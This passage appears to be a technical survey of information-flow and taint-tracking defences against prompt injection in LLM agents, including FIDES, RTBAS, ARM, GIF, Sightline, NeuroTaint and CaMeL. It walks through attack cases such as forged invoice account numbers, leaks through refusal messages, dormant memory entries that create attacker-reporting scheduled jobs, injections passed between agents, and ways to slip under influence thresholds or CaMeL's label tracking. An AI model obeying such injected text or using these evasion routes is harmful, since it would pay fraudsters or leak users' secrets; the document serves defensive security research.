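Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay today's invoice from Acme, and the harness includes the address book in the input. In FIDES, labels can be sets of sources, with union as the join. Suppose the policy requires the `send_money` call and its payee argument to have no sources other than the user and the address book, but allows the amount to come from anywhere.

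| Step | New label | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the address book enter the conversation | {user, book} | {user, book} |
| The model calls `read_email` | {user, book} | {user, book} |
| The planner stores the email as `#mail` | {user, book, email} | {user, book} |
| The isolated model finds the amount in `#mail`, and the planner stores it as `#sum` | {user, book, email} | {user, book} |
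| The model calls `send_money` with Acme's account number and `#sum` | call and payee: {user, book}; amount: {user, book, email} | {user, book} |
| The planner stores the bank's confirmation as `#receipt` | {user, book, email} | {user, book} |

The payment passes the check. The confirmation inherits the email's label because the amount was an argument of the call. The main model therefore does not see the confirmation, but the harness can show it to the user.

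If the email contains "new bank details", the main model never receives them. It might still query the isolated model for an account number and use the result as the payee, but that argument would carry the source {email}, so the loop would block the call. The isolated model can also return a false amount from the email, and this policy does not restrict amounts.

A request to "pay whoever invoiced me today" is harder. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent, because the right tool calls depend on the data's contents. The model has to learn the supplier's name before it can choose an address-book entry. If it inspects `#mail`, the conversation's label becomes {user, book, email}. Every account number the model writes after that carries the same label, even one it copies correctly from the address book. The loop then blocks the payment, even though the payee rule allows an email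 to determine which known supplier to pay.

### The exception for small answers

For such cases, FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to a small set, such as yes or no, or a choice between Acme, Bolt and neither. The harness enforces this with constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing anything else. The label then records the answer's type as well as its sources, and a policy may accept an untrusted value if its type allows few enough possible values. An attacker who controls the email can still influence which known supplier gets paid, but cannot pass instructions to the main model.

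This is a form of endorsement. Its weakness is that the label records the type of an answer but not the number of answers. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so twenty such answers, which can distinguish about a million cases, carry the same label as one. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *The LLMbda Calculus* that the exception is hard to audit, because nobody can tell on a given run whether an accepted value is a harmless exception or a leak. Costa and colleagues left the exception out of their own tests because most of the tasks did not need it.

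### The guarantee and the benchmark

Garby and colleagues say that FIDES has a noninterference theorem for one specific agent loop, which can use any tools but has a fixed control structure. Costa and colleagues, who introduced FIDES, claim a weaker property, explicit secrecy. Explicit secrecy fixes a run's path and requires that path to have the same public effects on any two data stores that differ only in their secrets. It therefore allows implicit flows, such as a harmless message that the assistant sends only when a secret balance is high.

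The paper rejects noninterference because that property would essentially forbid any publicly visible tool call after a tool had read a secret. Its formal argument assumes that the model is deterministic, and its guarantee relies on the tools supplying correct labels.

The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no policy checks, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the simplest planner and 21 against FIDES. Hiding data from the model isn't enough, because the model can choose to inspect it. With checks, no injection succeeded against either planner. The benchmark recorded three successes against FIDES, but on inspection these were scoring errors, because it sometimes counted a call as a success even though the policy had blocked it.

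The zero depends on two choices in the set-up. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it, so the labels matched the attacks in advance. Their policy for `send_money` checked the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments. Under that policy, the invoice assistant could take an account number from a fraudulent invoice, pass it in a hidden variable and pay the fraudster. A developer has to add a check on the argument labels to enforce the payee rule.

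Security also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. These are the percentages with o1, a stronger OpenAI model, when there was no attack:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest planner, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Simplest planner, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

The loss was largest in Banking and Slack because over 40% of their tasks are data-dependent. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Better models will not remove the loss from such tasks, but they make fewer mistakes with variables, and completion on travel tasks rose from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with o1. Both models date from 2024, so the overall loss may well be smaller with current ones.

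### Asking the user less often

Some legitimate tasks need untrusted data to influence an action. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons and buy the special ingredients. The shopping list comes from a website, so no label-based policy can show that the purchase is safe. RTBAS asks the user to confirm such a call, but runs a call without asking if it satisfies the policy. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's GPTs, which asked for confirmation before every tool call, which can tire users into approving without reading.

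RTBAS also tries to keep unnecessary labels out of the conversation. Before each step, a screener picks out the parts of the history that matter for the next response, and RTBAS redacts the rest so that the next call does not take on their labels. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, a measure of how strongly each part of the input affects the output. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the policy and lost less than 2% of task completion. In a separate test of accidental leaks, on all but one task, it ran without confirmation the same calls that an ideal judge would have.

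*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of approvals by changing how the agent plans. Its agent, PRUDENTIA, uses the enforcement in FIDES unchanged, but its model has access to each tool's policy and the conversation's current label. Before revealing a hidden variable, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it intends to make next. This discourages it from reading untrusted text that it could have passed along unread.

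PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving the calls that follow from it. If an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve ten calls after the model reads it without endorsement. When no consequential call will follow, the model can skip the endorsement and let the label rise.

Endorsement weakens the policy check because the result then depends on the user's judgement of the email, even though the loop still examines each of the ten calls. For the invoice assistant, endorsing an email would also make the account numbers in it trusted, so the payee rule would no longer stop "new bank details". Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer an equivalent option for secrets, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

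They measured the total approvals on completed tasks and the share of tasks the agent completed without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark. Adding labels to the same agent reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the agent without labels. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, but FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%).

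On WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The user's tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

No real users took part in these experiments. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every call in a successful run and stop harmful calls during an attack. The figures therefore measure how often the agent has to ask for approval, but not whether people would make the right decision.

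### What a refusal reveals

The FIDES algorithm ends the run when the check fails. The version that Costa and colleagues tested instead returned a message, which itself carries information, so that the model could try something else.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) shows how an attacker can leak information through a denied call. An injected instruction makes an agent try to read `/etc/shadow`, the file in which Linux stores password hashes. The monitor denies the call, so no secret data enters the conversation. But if the error is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the model can infer that the file exists. The agent then sends an email saying that it does. The email contains no text from a protected file, so an ordinary taint tracker would not block it.

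Chinaei's monitor, ARM, keeps a provenance graph, a record of which results went into which calls. It adds a node for every refused call and draws a "counterfactual" edge from that node to the next call, because the refusal may have influenced it. ARM blocks any call that such an edge reaches. Chinaei tested ARM on three scripted attacks, including the one with the password file. ARM blocked all three in under a millisecond each, while a simple tracker that only looked for values in the agent's history missed them all. Each attack was designed so that detecting it required a feature the simple tracker lacked, and the test used no live model, so it does not show how often ARM would interfere with legitimate work.

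Chinaei acknowledges that the rule can block a harmless call that happens to follow a refusal, and that it can miss a leak that takes several steps. Under a literal reading of the published algorithm, blocks would also cascade, because ARM would count each blocked call as a new refusal and block the next call too.

Refusals can also leak information through a retry mechanism. Garby and colleagues describe such a leak in CaMeL, an agent system that tracks labels through generated code. Ordinary Python code outside the tracked part restarts the program after a refusal, and an attacker can repeat this to extract a secret one bit at a time.

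A model's own caution can also leak information. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone asks an agent to clean up a list that mixes genuine and invented records. The agent declines to delete the genuine records, revealing which ones they are. The paper's defence places a check outside the model on every call that writes or shares data. In tests with live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was zero, compared with 34.7% under an earlier defence.

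### Labels lost in memory and files

In the FIDES algorithm, data keeps its label when a tool writes it to storage. A real harness has to save the label with the data and restore it when the data is read, possibly weeks later and in another program. Suppose the invoice assistant saves an email as a note and reads the note in a new session. If the harness treats local files as trusted, an account number from the email satisfies the payee rule.

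Labels that depend on location have the same problem. Microsoft's extension for GitHub marks everything from private repositories as trusted. If an employee pastes a stranger's message into a private repository, the agent receives the message with a trusted label.

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) studies attacks that lie dormant in storage like this. Its main example uses OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs continuously on its owner's computer. An attacker emails a tip about a "daily health-check" and includes a web address. The assistant saves a summary of the email in its memory. Days later the owner asks it to set up the health check from the email, and it creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. The request came from the owner, so checking who made it does not reveal the attack.

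OpenClaw puts a warning around untrusted text in the model's input. Maloyan and Namiot gave a reasoning model this warning, the stored note and the owner's request. The model produced a valid call with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials. The probe is small, but it supports their decision to put enforcement outside the model.

Their defence specifies ten hooks, points in the harness where labelling or checking code runs. Five maintain labels:

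- when a message arrives;
- when the agent writes to memory;
- when it reads from memory;
- when it creates or changes a skill (a stored set of instructions) or a plugin;
- when it loads one.

The other five decide whether an action may proceed:

- when the model constructs a tool call;
- before a shell command;
- before a file write outside a scratch area;
- before a change to scheduled jobs;
- before a message or other data leaves the computer.

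The gate at these last five hooks allows an action only if the owner trusts every source behind it or has approved that exact action. The sources include everything the model has seen during the session. The text of the tool call inherits all of their labels, so paraphrasing an attacker's instruction does not remove its label. An approval contains a hash of the action and its inputs, expires after a time and works only once. It arrives through a separate trusted device that the model cannot control.

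The gate treats an unlabeled item as if it could have come from any untrusted source, and it refuses an action if the harness cannot list the action's inputs. A lost label therefore causes an unnecessary refusal or approval request instead of an unnoticed attack. However, after a single untrusted email early in a session, every later consequential action may require approval.

Maloyan and Namiot give a soundness theorem for this gate, meaning that every action it lets through has only trusted sources or a fresh approval for that exact action. One of the theorem's seven assumptions is that every read and write of the agent's data passes through one of the ten hooks, which is most of what a proof of complete mediation would have to show. Their software implements five of the hooks, around the path that creates scheduled jobs, and its 42 tests use stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw. They have not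 yet measured how well the defence works in use.

### Which calls the tracking covers

Only one line of the FIDES algorithm runs tools, and the policy check comes immediately before it, so every tool call in the algorithm is checked. But the algorithm represents a tool as a function that takes stored data and arguments and returns new stored data and a result. It does not cover other code in the harness that might contact the bank. Garby and colleagues stress that this kind of guarantee holds only for the parts of a system that the tracking covers.

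ARM has the same limit. Chinaei proves that untrusted data cannot lead to an allowed call without passing a check, but the proof assumes that every call goes through ARM's proxy. Chinaei concedes that this assumption depends on how the system is deployed and that code alone cannot guarantee it. Maloyan and Namiot require a sandbox around the agent because their gate cannot act when a skill bypasses the hooks.

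Coverage is also incomplete in practice. Microsoft and GitHub added an experimental option for label tracking to Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. So far it enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's own server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to external tools. For each tool on a new server, a developer using Microsoft's separate labelling gateway has to describe the output format, write a function that computes the labels and choose a policy. A mistake in any of these becomes part of the trusted base.

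Taint tracking also does not stop `run_shell` from reaching the bank without `send_money`. If the user asks the assistant to run a script, the call has the label {user} and passes the check, whatever the script does. To label the script's output soundly, FIDES also needs a list of everything the script might read or write. For an arbitrary shell command, that list must include every file and service the command can reach. Once one of those files contained text from an email, a single command would spread the email's label to all the others.

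## Which label a model's output should carry

As with a shell command, the harness has to label a model's output without knowing which inputs shaped it. Assuming that all of them did is safe, but it soon marks almost everything in a long conversation as untrusted. Researchers have looked for ways to tell which inputs matter, but most of these methods sometimes miss an input that influenced the output, and a single miss is enough to invalidate a proof.

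### Why a model call has no summary

When a program calls outside code, a dataflow analysis usually uses a summary that lists the inputs that can reach the result. For a function that looks up a supplier's account number, the summary would list the address book. A developer can write the summary once, from the function's code, and use it for every call.

Nobody can write such a summary for a language model by reading its code. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that inserts a user's query into three different prompts. If the prompt asks for a French translation, the output carries the query's whole content. If it asks for a sentiment score from 1 to 5, the output is only a digit. If it asks for Python code, the query is turned into something the program may run. The same query needs a different summary for each prompt, and sometimes the model ignores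 the query altogether.

The model's structure does not rule out any flow either. Most language models are transformers, which compute each new token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF* that any token may weakly affect any later one, so an analysis that requires zero flow is either too conservative or needs too much computation. Without further evidence, the only label sure to cover every influence is the join of all the input labels, which is the rule in FIDES.

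### One untrusted message among twenty

Suppose a conversation with the invoice assistant has twenty messages. Odd-numbered messages are inputs and even-numbered ones are the model's responses. Message 5 is an email from a stranger, and the other nine inputs come from the user. The model uses the email only in responses 6 and 8. In message 19 the user types an account number and asks the assistant to pay it, and response 20 is the `send_money` call.

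Under the join, responses 2 and 4 have the label {user}. Response 6 and every later response have the label {user, email}, because the email stays in the input. Eight of the ten responses therefore carry the email's label, although only two of them used the email. The check blocks the payment even though the user supplied the account number. Deleting the email just before response 20 would not help, because seven earlier responses in the input also carry its label.

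Longer conversations are more likely to include an untrusted message. If each message independently has a 5% chance of coming from an untrusted source, the chance that every message comes from a trusted one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, for twenty messages and about 5% for sixty. Štorek and colleagues call this taint explosion. FIDES can postpone it by hiding tool results in variables, but the join applies as soon as the model reads a variable.

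### Leaving messages out and asking again

The surest way to stop a message from influencing an answer is to remove it from the input. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose to keep only the labels of the inputs that influenced the output. As Costa and colleagues describe the method, it has three steps:

1. Work out which messages influenced the model's response.
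2. Generate the response again from those messages alone.
3. Give the new response the join of their labels.

For the payment in response 20, the harness might keep only message 19 and the user's earlier instructions. The new response would have the label {user} and pass the check. To get that label, the harness must leave out the email and all seven responses that inherited its label, including five that never used the email.

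Siddiqui and colleagues built one version of their method for a model that receives retrieved documents in its prompt and another for a k-nearest-neighbours language model, which bases its predictions partly on similar passages in a stored collection. They compared both with a baseline that uses introspection to predict the output's label. In an agent setting, their method assigned a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85% of cases. This figure indicates how much restriction the method removes, but not how often the label still covers everything that influenced the output.

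The label is defensible because the harness regenerates the answer using only the messages whose labels the answer carries. If the harness kept the original answer and dropped some labels, the remaining labels would be an estimate, because the model had read the excluded messages when it wrote that answer.

However, the excluded messages can affect the choice of what to exclude. An attacker could word an email so that the analysis discards the user's instruction "never pay Bolt". The email would then have changed the new answer even though the answer contains nothing from it. The label is sound only if the selection does not depend on excluded content, or if the policy allows that kind of influence. A harness can meet the first condition by selecting on labels alone, for example by removing every untrusted message, but then the answer can't use the email. The method also needs at least one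 extra model call, and the shorter input may produce a worse answer, although Costa and colleagues describe the answers as comparable in usefulness.

### Sorting flows into 24 kinds

Xu and colleagues tried to supply the missing summaries by classifying what models do with their inputs. They started with Python files on GitHub that call language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reconstructed each prompt, filled it with plausible values and generated an output. This produced 9,083 input-output pairs from 4,154 files.

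Their taxonomy ranks flows by how much of the input survives:

| Level | What survives | Example with an email to the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The wording | The account number appears in a payment |
| Semantic | The meaning | "Settle by Friday" becomes "due before the weekend" |
| Compressed | The main points | A long contract becomes two sentences |
| Signal | A decision or score | The output is "urgent: yes" |
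| Blocked | Nothing visible | The email's footer leaves no trace |

A second dimension records whether the output is prose, structured data or something executable, since a paraphrase is usually harmless in prose but may be an attack in a database command. Two of the researchers derived 15 labels from these dimensions, and nine more were added after a review of 200 pairs. One input can have several labels. GPT-5.2 then labelled all the pairs. On a sample of 200, its chance-corrected agreement with the human consensus was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. About 15% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, so for programs like these, even a perfect summary would remove only a modest share of the labels.

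The taint analysis drops an input's taint if all the labels it has from the taxonomy belong to four blocked kinds: the model ignored the input, lacked context, lacked a capability or refused. Xu and colleagues tested this on 353 pairs of an input and a dangerous operation, such as running a string as code. Attacker-controlled content could actually reach the operation in 110 of those pairs.

| Method | Real flows missed, of 110 | False alarms, of 243 |
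|---|---|---|
| Propagate every label | 0 | 243 |
| Drop labels using the taxonomy | 2 | 204 |
| Use the taxonomy, then have a model check the code | 14 | 2 |

The taxonomy alone removed only 39 false alarms, because in most of the remaining ones the model used the input but its output never reached the operation. The third method has Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for a path through the code. It eliminated nearly all the false alarms but missed twelve more real flows, typically where data passed through a framework or a chain of callbacks.

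The taxonomy therefore gives an estimate with an error rate, and that rate may not carry over to attacks. An "Ignored" label means only that the model ignored one value in one prompt, and an attacker can choose another value. In six real vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, the personal assistant, the label changed after the fix. Before each fix, the model acted on the injected content, and the input was labeled "Content Expansion". Afterward, the label was "Ignored" in five cases and "Policy Refusal" in one. A label from an ordinary run is therefore not reliable for a later run with hostile text.

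### Measuring influence inside the model

Geometric Information Flow, or GIF, replaces categories with a quantity. A transformer represents each token as a vector of numbers. Štorek and colleagues add a small random disturbance U to the vectors of one passage and ask how much the next token Y reveals about it. Their measure is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is zero exactly when Y is independent of U. Computing it exactly is infeasible for a large model, so they prove an upper bound:

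```
I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(Id + τM) + o(τ)   as τ → 0
M = Jᵀ Wᵀ F W J
```

Here τ is the variance of the disturbance, Id is the identity matrix, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The matrix J describes how the model's internal state responds to small changes in the passage, W turns that state into a score for each possible token, and F describes how changes in the scores alter the tokens' probabilities. If the passage barely affects the probabilities, M and the bound are both small.

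In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF computes 82 bits of flow from that instruction into the recommendation, 27 bits from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 bits from the remaining text.

Lean has checked the proof of the bound. The theorem requires the model to be almost linear near the actual input and covers only disturbances that shrink towards zero, so Štorek and colleagues call GIF locally sound. The bound does not cover an attacker replacing one email with a completely different one, which is the comparison that noninterference requires.

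The software also computes a cheaper quantity than the one in the theorem. It estimates the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, from random probes. With enough probes, a corrected version of the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

```
I(U; Y) ≤ (τ/2) · estimate / (1 − ε) + o(τ)
number of probes ≥ 2 + 4 / (ε√δ)
```

For a relative error ε of 0.5 and a failure probability δ of 1%, this requires 82 probes. Ranking passages by influence, the main use in the experiments, takes far less computation.

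Those experiments tested whether injected text ranks higher in runs where an attack succeeds. On AgentDojo, averaged over six models, GIF scored a run with a successful attack above a run without one about 91% of the time when the score used the 50 highest-ranked tokens. The attention scores from RTBAS did so 84% of the time. On AgentDAM, a benchmark of privacy leaks, GIF's figure fell to 75%. An oracle supplied the location of the injected or private text, so these results measure the ranking and not a complete detector.

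GIF has a more basic weakness when the model is confident. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that GIF's signal vanishes as the probability of the likeliest token approaches 1. In its example, adapted here to the invoice assistant, a model chooses between Bolt and Acme according to a number u set by the email. At u = 1 it chooses Bolt with near certainty, and at u = −1 it chooses Acme. If the model reacts strongly enough to u, the measured influence at u = 1 is below one millionth, because small disturbances don't change a near-certain choice. Yet the email alone decides who gets paid. Such confidence is common. In about a fifth of the outputs of one model tested in the paper, the top choice had more than a 99% chance.

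Their own tool, *Sightline*, relies on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions. To first order, an input can affect the output only through positions that attend to it. But attention gives nearly every input some weight, and the paper proves that even a tiny weight cannot rule out a flow, since different content could attract much more attention. The tool therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, and sets its threshold statistically:

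```
take one real flow from each of n groups of code repositories
k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋
threshold = the k-th lowest score among these n flows
```

With 999 groups and a permitted miss rate α of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. *Sightline* keeps an input's label if the input's score reaches the threshold and drops the label otherwise. In tests on four models, it missed about 1% of real flows and removed 44% to 66% of unnecessary labels. On AgentDojo, with α at 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, and none of the 34 attack calls got past a policy like the one in FIDES.

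The miss rate is an average, and it holds only if new calls and calibration calls are like random draws from the same pool. An attacker who searches for inputs that score below the threshold violates this condition. The same problem affects the classifier error rates of Solko-Breslin and colleagues. The AgentDojo attacks were not designed to fool *Sightline*, so the 34 blocked calls do not test it against such an attacker.

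### Following influence through memory

If the harness saves data without a label, labelling single calls does not recover the lost link. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which examines whole runs after they finish. It builds a graph of tool calls and memory operations, stores taint labels with saved content and restores the labels when a later session reads that content. In one test case, an agent saves a confidential forecast and copies it into a report three days later.

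Whenever a run reaches a sink, NeuroTaint takes each untrusted source that the graph connects to it and looks for evidence of influence:

1. It searches for a unique marker that it attached to the source text.
2. It compares the wording of the source and the tool's arguments.
3. It compares their meaning, using numerical representations of the texts.
4. It repeats that comparison for small pieces of the source, in case a long page hides a short instruction.
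5. If all of these fail, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call with neutral text in place of the source.

The last step is meant for implicit flows, but it relies on a model's prediction about a run that never happened. It also tests only one source at a time. *Sightline* proves that removing one copy of duplicated content may have no effect, so an attacker who sends the same instruction in two emails might evade this step.

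Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own across 20 agent frameworks. Half contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of the 13 misses involved text that had become less similar to the source, often through repeated paraphrasing. The other three involved indirect influence on the agent's decision.

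Their version of FIDES missed 92 flows, but this is a poor test of conservative labels. It reported nothing on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses, and it did not keep labels between sessions. A tracker that applied the join everywhere and saved every label should catch all 200 flows, but it would raise many more false alarms. NeuroTaint gives an estimate that should raise fewer false alarms than such a tracker, but it missed 6.5% of the flows on this benchmark.

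### What one missed flow does to a proof

The payee check depends on a short chain of reasoning:

```
true sources ⊆ label          the label is sound
label ⊆ {user, book}          the check succeeds
therefore: true sources ⊆ {user, book}
```

If a method wrongly drops {email} from an account number, the first line is false and the conclusion no longer follows. The harness still checks the payment, so mediation holds in the narrow sense that no payment skips the check. But the theorem that every allowed payment obeys the policy fails. Of the four obligations, the one violated is containment, because the monitor verified a payment to an account number from a trusted source, while the actual payment went to an account number from an email.

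The theorem covers all runs, so one such case refutes it, even if the miss rate is low. If each attack has an independent 1% chance of losing its label, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is about 63%, and an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it. The error also spreads to later sessions if the assistant saves the mislabelled number. An unnecessary label, by contrast, leads only to a refusal or a request for approval.

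Influence estimates can still help with enforcement if they never remove a label by themselves. A harness could use them to choose which messages to leave out before regenerating an answer. A wrong estimate may make the answer worse, but it is still generated only from the remaining messages. A harness could also use the conservative join to decide when to ask for approval, and GIF to show the user which passage probably prompted the call.

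Štorek and colleagues tested something similar with a language model as the reviewer. For each action, the reviewer saw only the one to three most influential passages, with brief context. Its detection scores were 97% to 122% of those it achieved when it read the full run. With one passage per action, it used about a third as many tokens as with the full run on two prompt-injection benchmarks.

Missed flows matter even less in an audit, because the actions have already happened and a miss doesn't authorise anything. Cai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged. The two stages together identified 89.5% of the real flows with no false alarms. An investigator can use this method to trace a fraudulent payment to the email behind it, but it would be too unreliable to approve the payment in advance.

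## Interpreters that track flows through generated code

CaMeL, a 2025 agent system from Google DeepMind and others, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, so the harness does not have to estimate how such text influenced the choice. That model writes a program from the user's request alone. A second model reads untrusted data but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, carries the data's labels through it and checks a policy at each tool call.

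### The dual-model pattern and its gap

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed separating a planning model that can call tools from an isolated model that reads untrusted text. FIDES uses the same split. An ordinary software controller gives the planning model only variable names in place of their contents. As in FIDES, the planning model can still see an answer if it comes from a small fixed set.

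Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model also undoes the protection.

Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, found a gap that remains even when the controller makes no such mistake. Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model protects the choice of actions but not the data that goes into them. For example, the planning model chooses `send_money`, but a forged invoice supplies the account number. FIDES leaves the same gap when a policy checks the call but not its arguments.

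### How CaMeL runs a program

CaMeL closes the gap with labels. The planning model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, a language that current models write well. For a request to pay Acme's latest invoice, the program might be:

```
email  = read_email("latest invoice from Acme")
amount = ask_isolated_model("Find the amount due", email, Number)
payee  = address_book["Acme"]
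send_money(payee, amount)
```

CaMeL's interpreter evaluates this program piece by piece and records which values each new value was computed from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a value's label as having two parts, the sources of the value and the set of people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but in most security research a capability is an unforgeable value that lets a program perform some action.

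Here `email` and `amount` have the email among their sources, while `payee` comes only from the user's request and the address book. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool, which is a Python function. It receives the arguments and their labels and returns a decision with a reason. For the payee rule it would be:

```
allow send_money(payee, amount)
    if and only if sources(payee) ⊆ {user, book}
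```

This payment passes the policy check. If the program had taken the account number from the invoice, `payee` would carry the email's label and the policy would deny the call. The agent could then ask the user for approval.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the design as the first defence to claim strong guarantees without adding more AI. The design also helps protect privacy, because the company that hosts the planning model never receives the user's emails, and a smaller isolated model could run on the user's own computer. Willison's main worry was that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, a task Willison found hard even after two decades in application security.

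Another drawback is that the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add such descriptions to every tool in their benchmarks. They consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

### What a fixed program guarantees

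Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's main structural guarantee control-flow integrity. The run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add branches. An injected instruction to delete files has no effect if the program contains no call that deletes files.

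How much protection this gives depends on the program. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on a task in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file could trigger any of them. With the policy checks switched off, two injections succeeded. Neither run violated control-flow integrity, because every action was already in the plan.

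Writing a plan in advance doesn't suit some tasks, such as operating a computer through its screen, where an agent normally looks at the screen before each click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a planner that writes a branching program for the screens it anticipates and calls a vision model to find buttons during the run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, this design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

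### CaMeL's results and successors

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, but later reruns by other groups gave lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. *Kairos* reports that, with policies enforced and GPT-4.1 as both of CaMeL's models, an average of 0.2% of attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 40.7% of tasks under attack. These results are not directly comparable, because the groups adapted CaMeL's code to their own set-ups and used other models. In both reruns, though, few or no attacks succeeded and most tasks failed.

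CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the generated program before it runs. It translates the program into a finite-state machine whose states are points in the program, marked with the tools called so far and the taint on each argument. A model checker, which explores every path through the machine, then tests rules about whole runs, such as a rule that an agent handling security incidents must eventually close every ticket it opens. A monitor that only blocks actions can't enforce this rule, but CaMeLoT can reject a program with a path that never makes the closing call. It describes that path to the planning model so the model can repair the program. CaMeLoT may reject safe programs because it lets loops run any number of times. It also cannot test rules that depend on concrete values, which it leaves to CaMeL's runtime checks.

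Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee fails when agents call other agents. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, in which the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator's program pasted the resulting summary into its request to a notification agent:

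```
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie: " + summary)
```

The notification agent treated the whole string as its user's request, so its planning model read the injected instruction and added an email to its program. All three agents ran CaMeL without policies.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it crosses to the other agent. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL, averaged over five models. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL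 lowered completion for those two by less than one further point.

### A label missing from the branch not taken

CaMeL's policies depend on correct labels, but CaMeL has no proof that its labels are correct. Tallam and Miller called for such a proof, written in a proof assistant. Garby and colleagues then showed that no such proof could succeed for the interpreter as it stood, because it fails to track secrets in at least two ways.

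Suppose a bank balance is secret and a program must not reveal it to outsiders. CaMeL blocks an email that the program sends only if the balance is high, because the decision to send it depends on a secret. The leak needs two intermediate variables:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > 10000:  tmp = False
if tmp:              rich = False
if rich:             send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

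CaMeL raises a variable's label when an assignment runs under a secret condition, but it doesn't raise the labels of variables that only the other branch would have changed.

| | Balance 20,000 | Balance 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| After the first `if` | `tmp` is False and secret | `tmp` is True and public |
| After the second `if` | assignment skipped; `rich` is True and public | `rich` is False and public |
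| Last line | email sent | no email |

In both runs `rich` ends up public, even though it always equals the answer to a question about the secret. The last condition therefore looks harmless, so the policy allows the email, which violates noninterference.

The example comes from Fenton in 1974, and Denning put it into ordinary program code. It exploits an implicit flow through an assignment that never runs. Denning and Denning's compiler check would catch this flow by examining both branches before the program runs.

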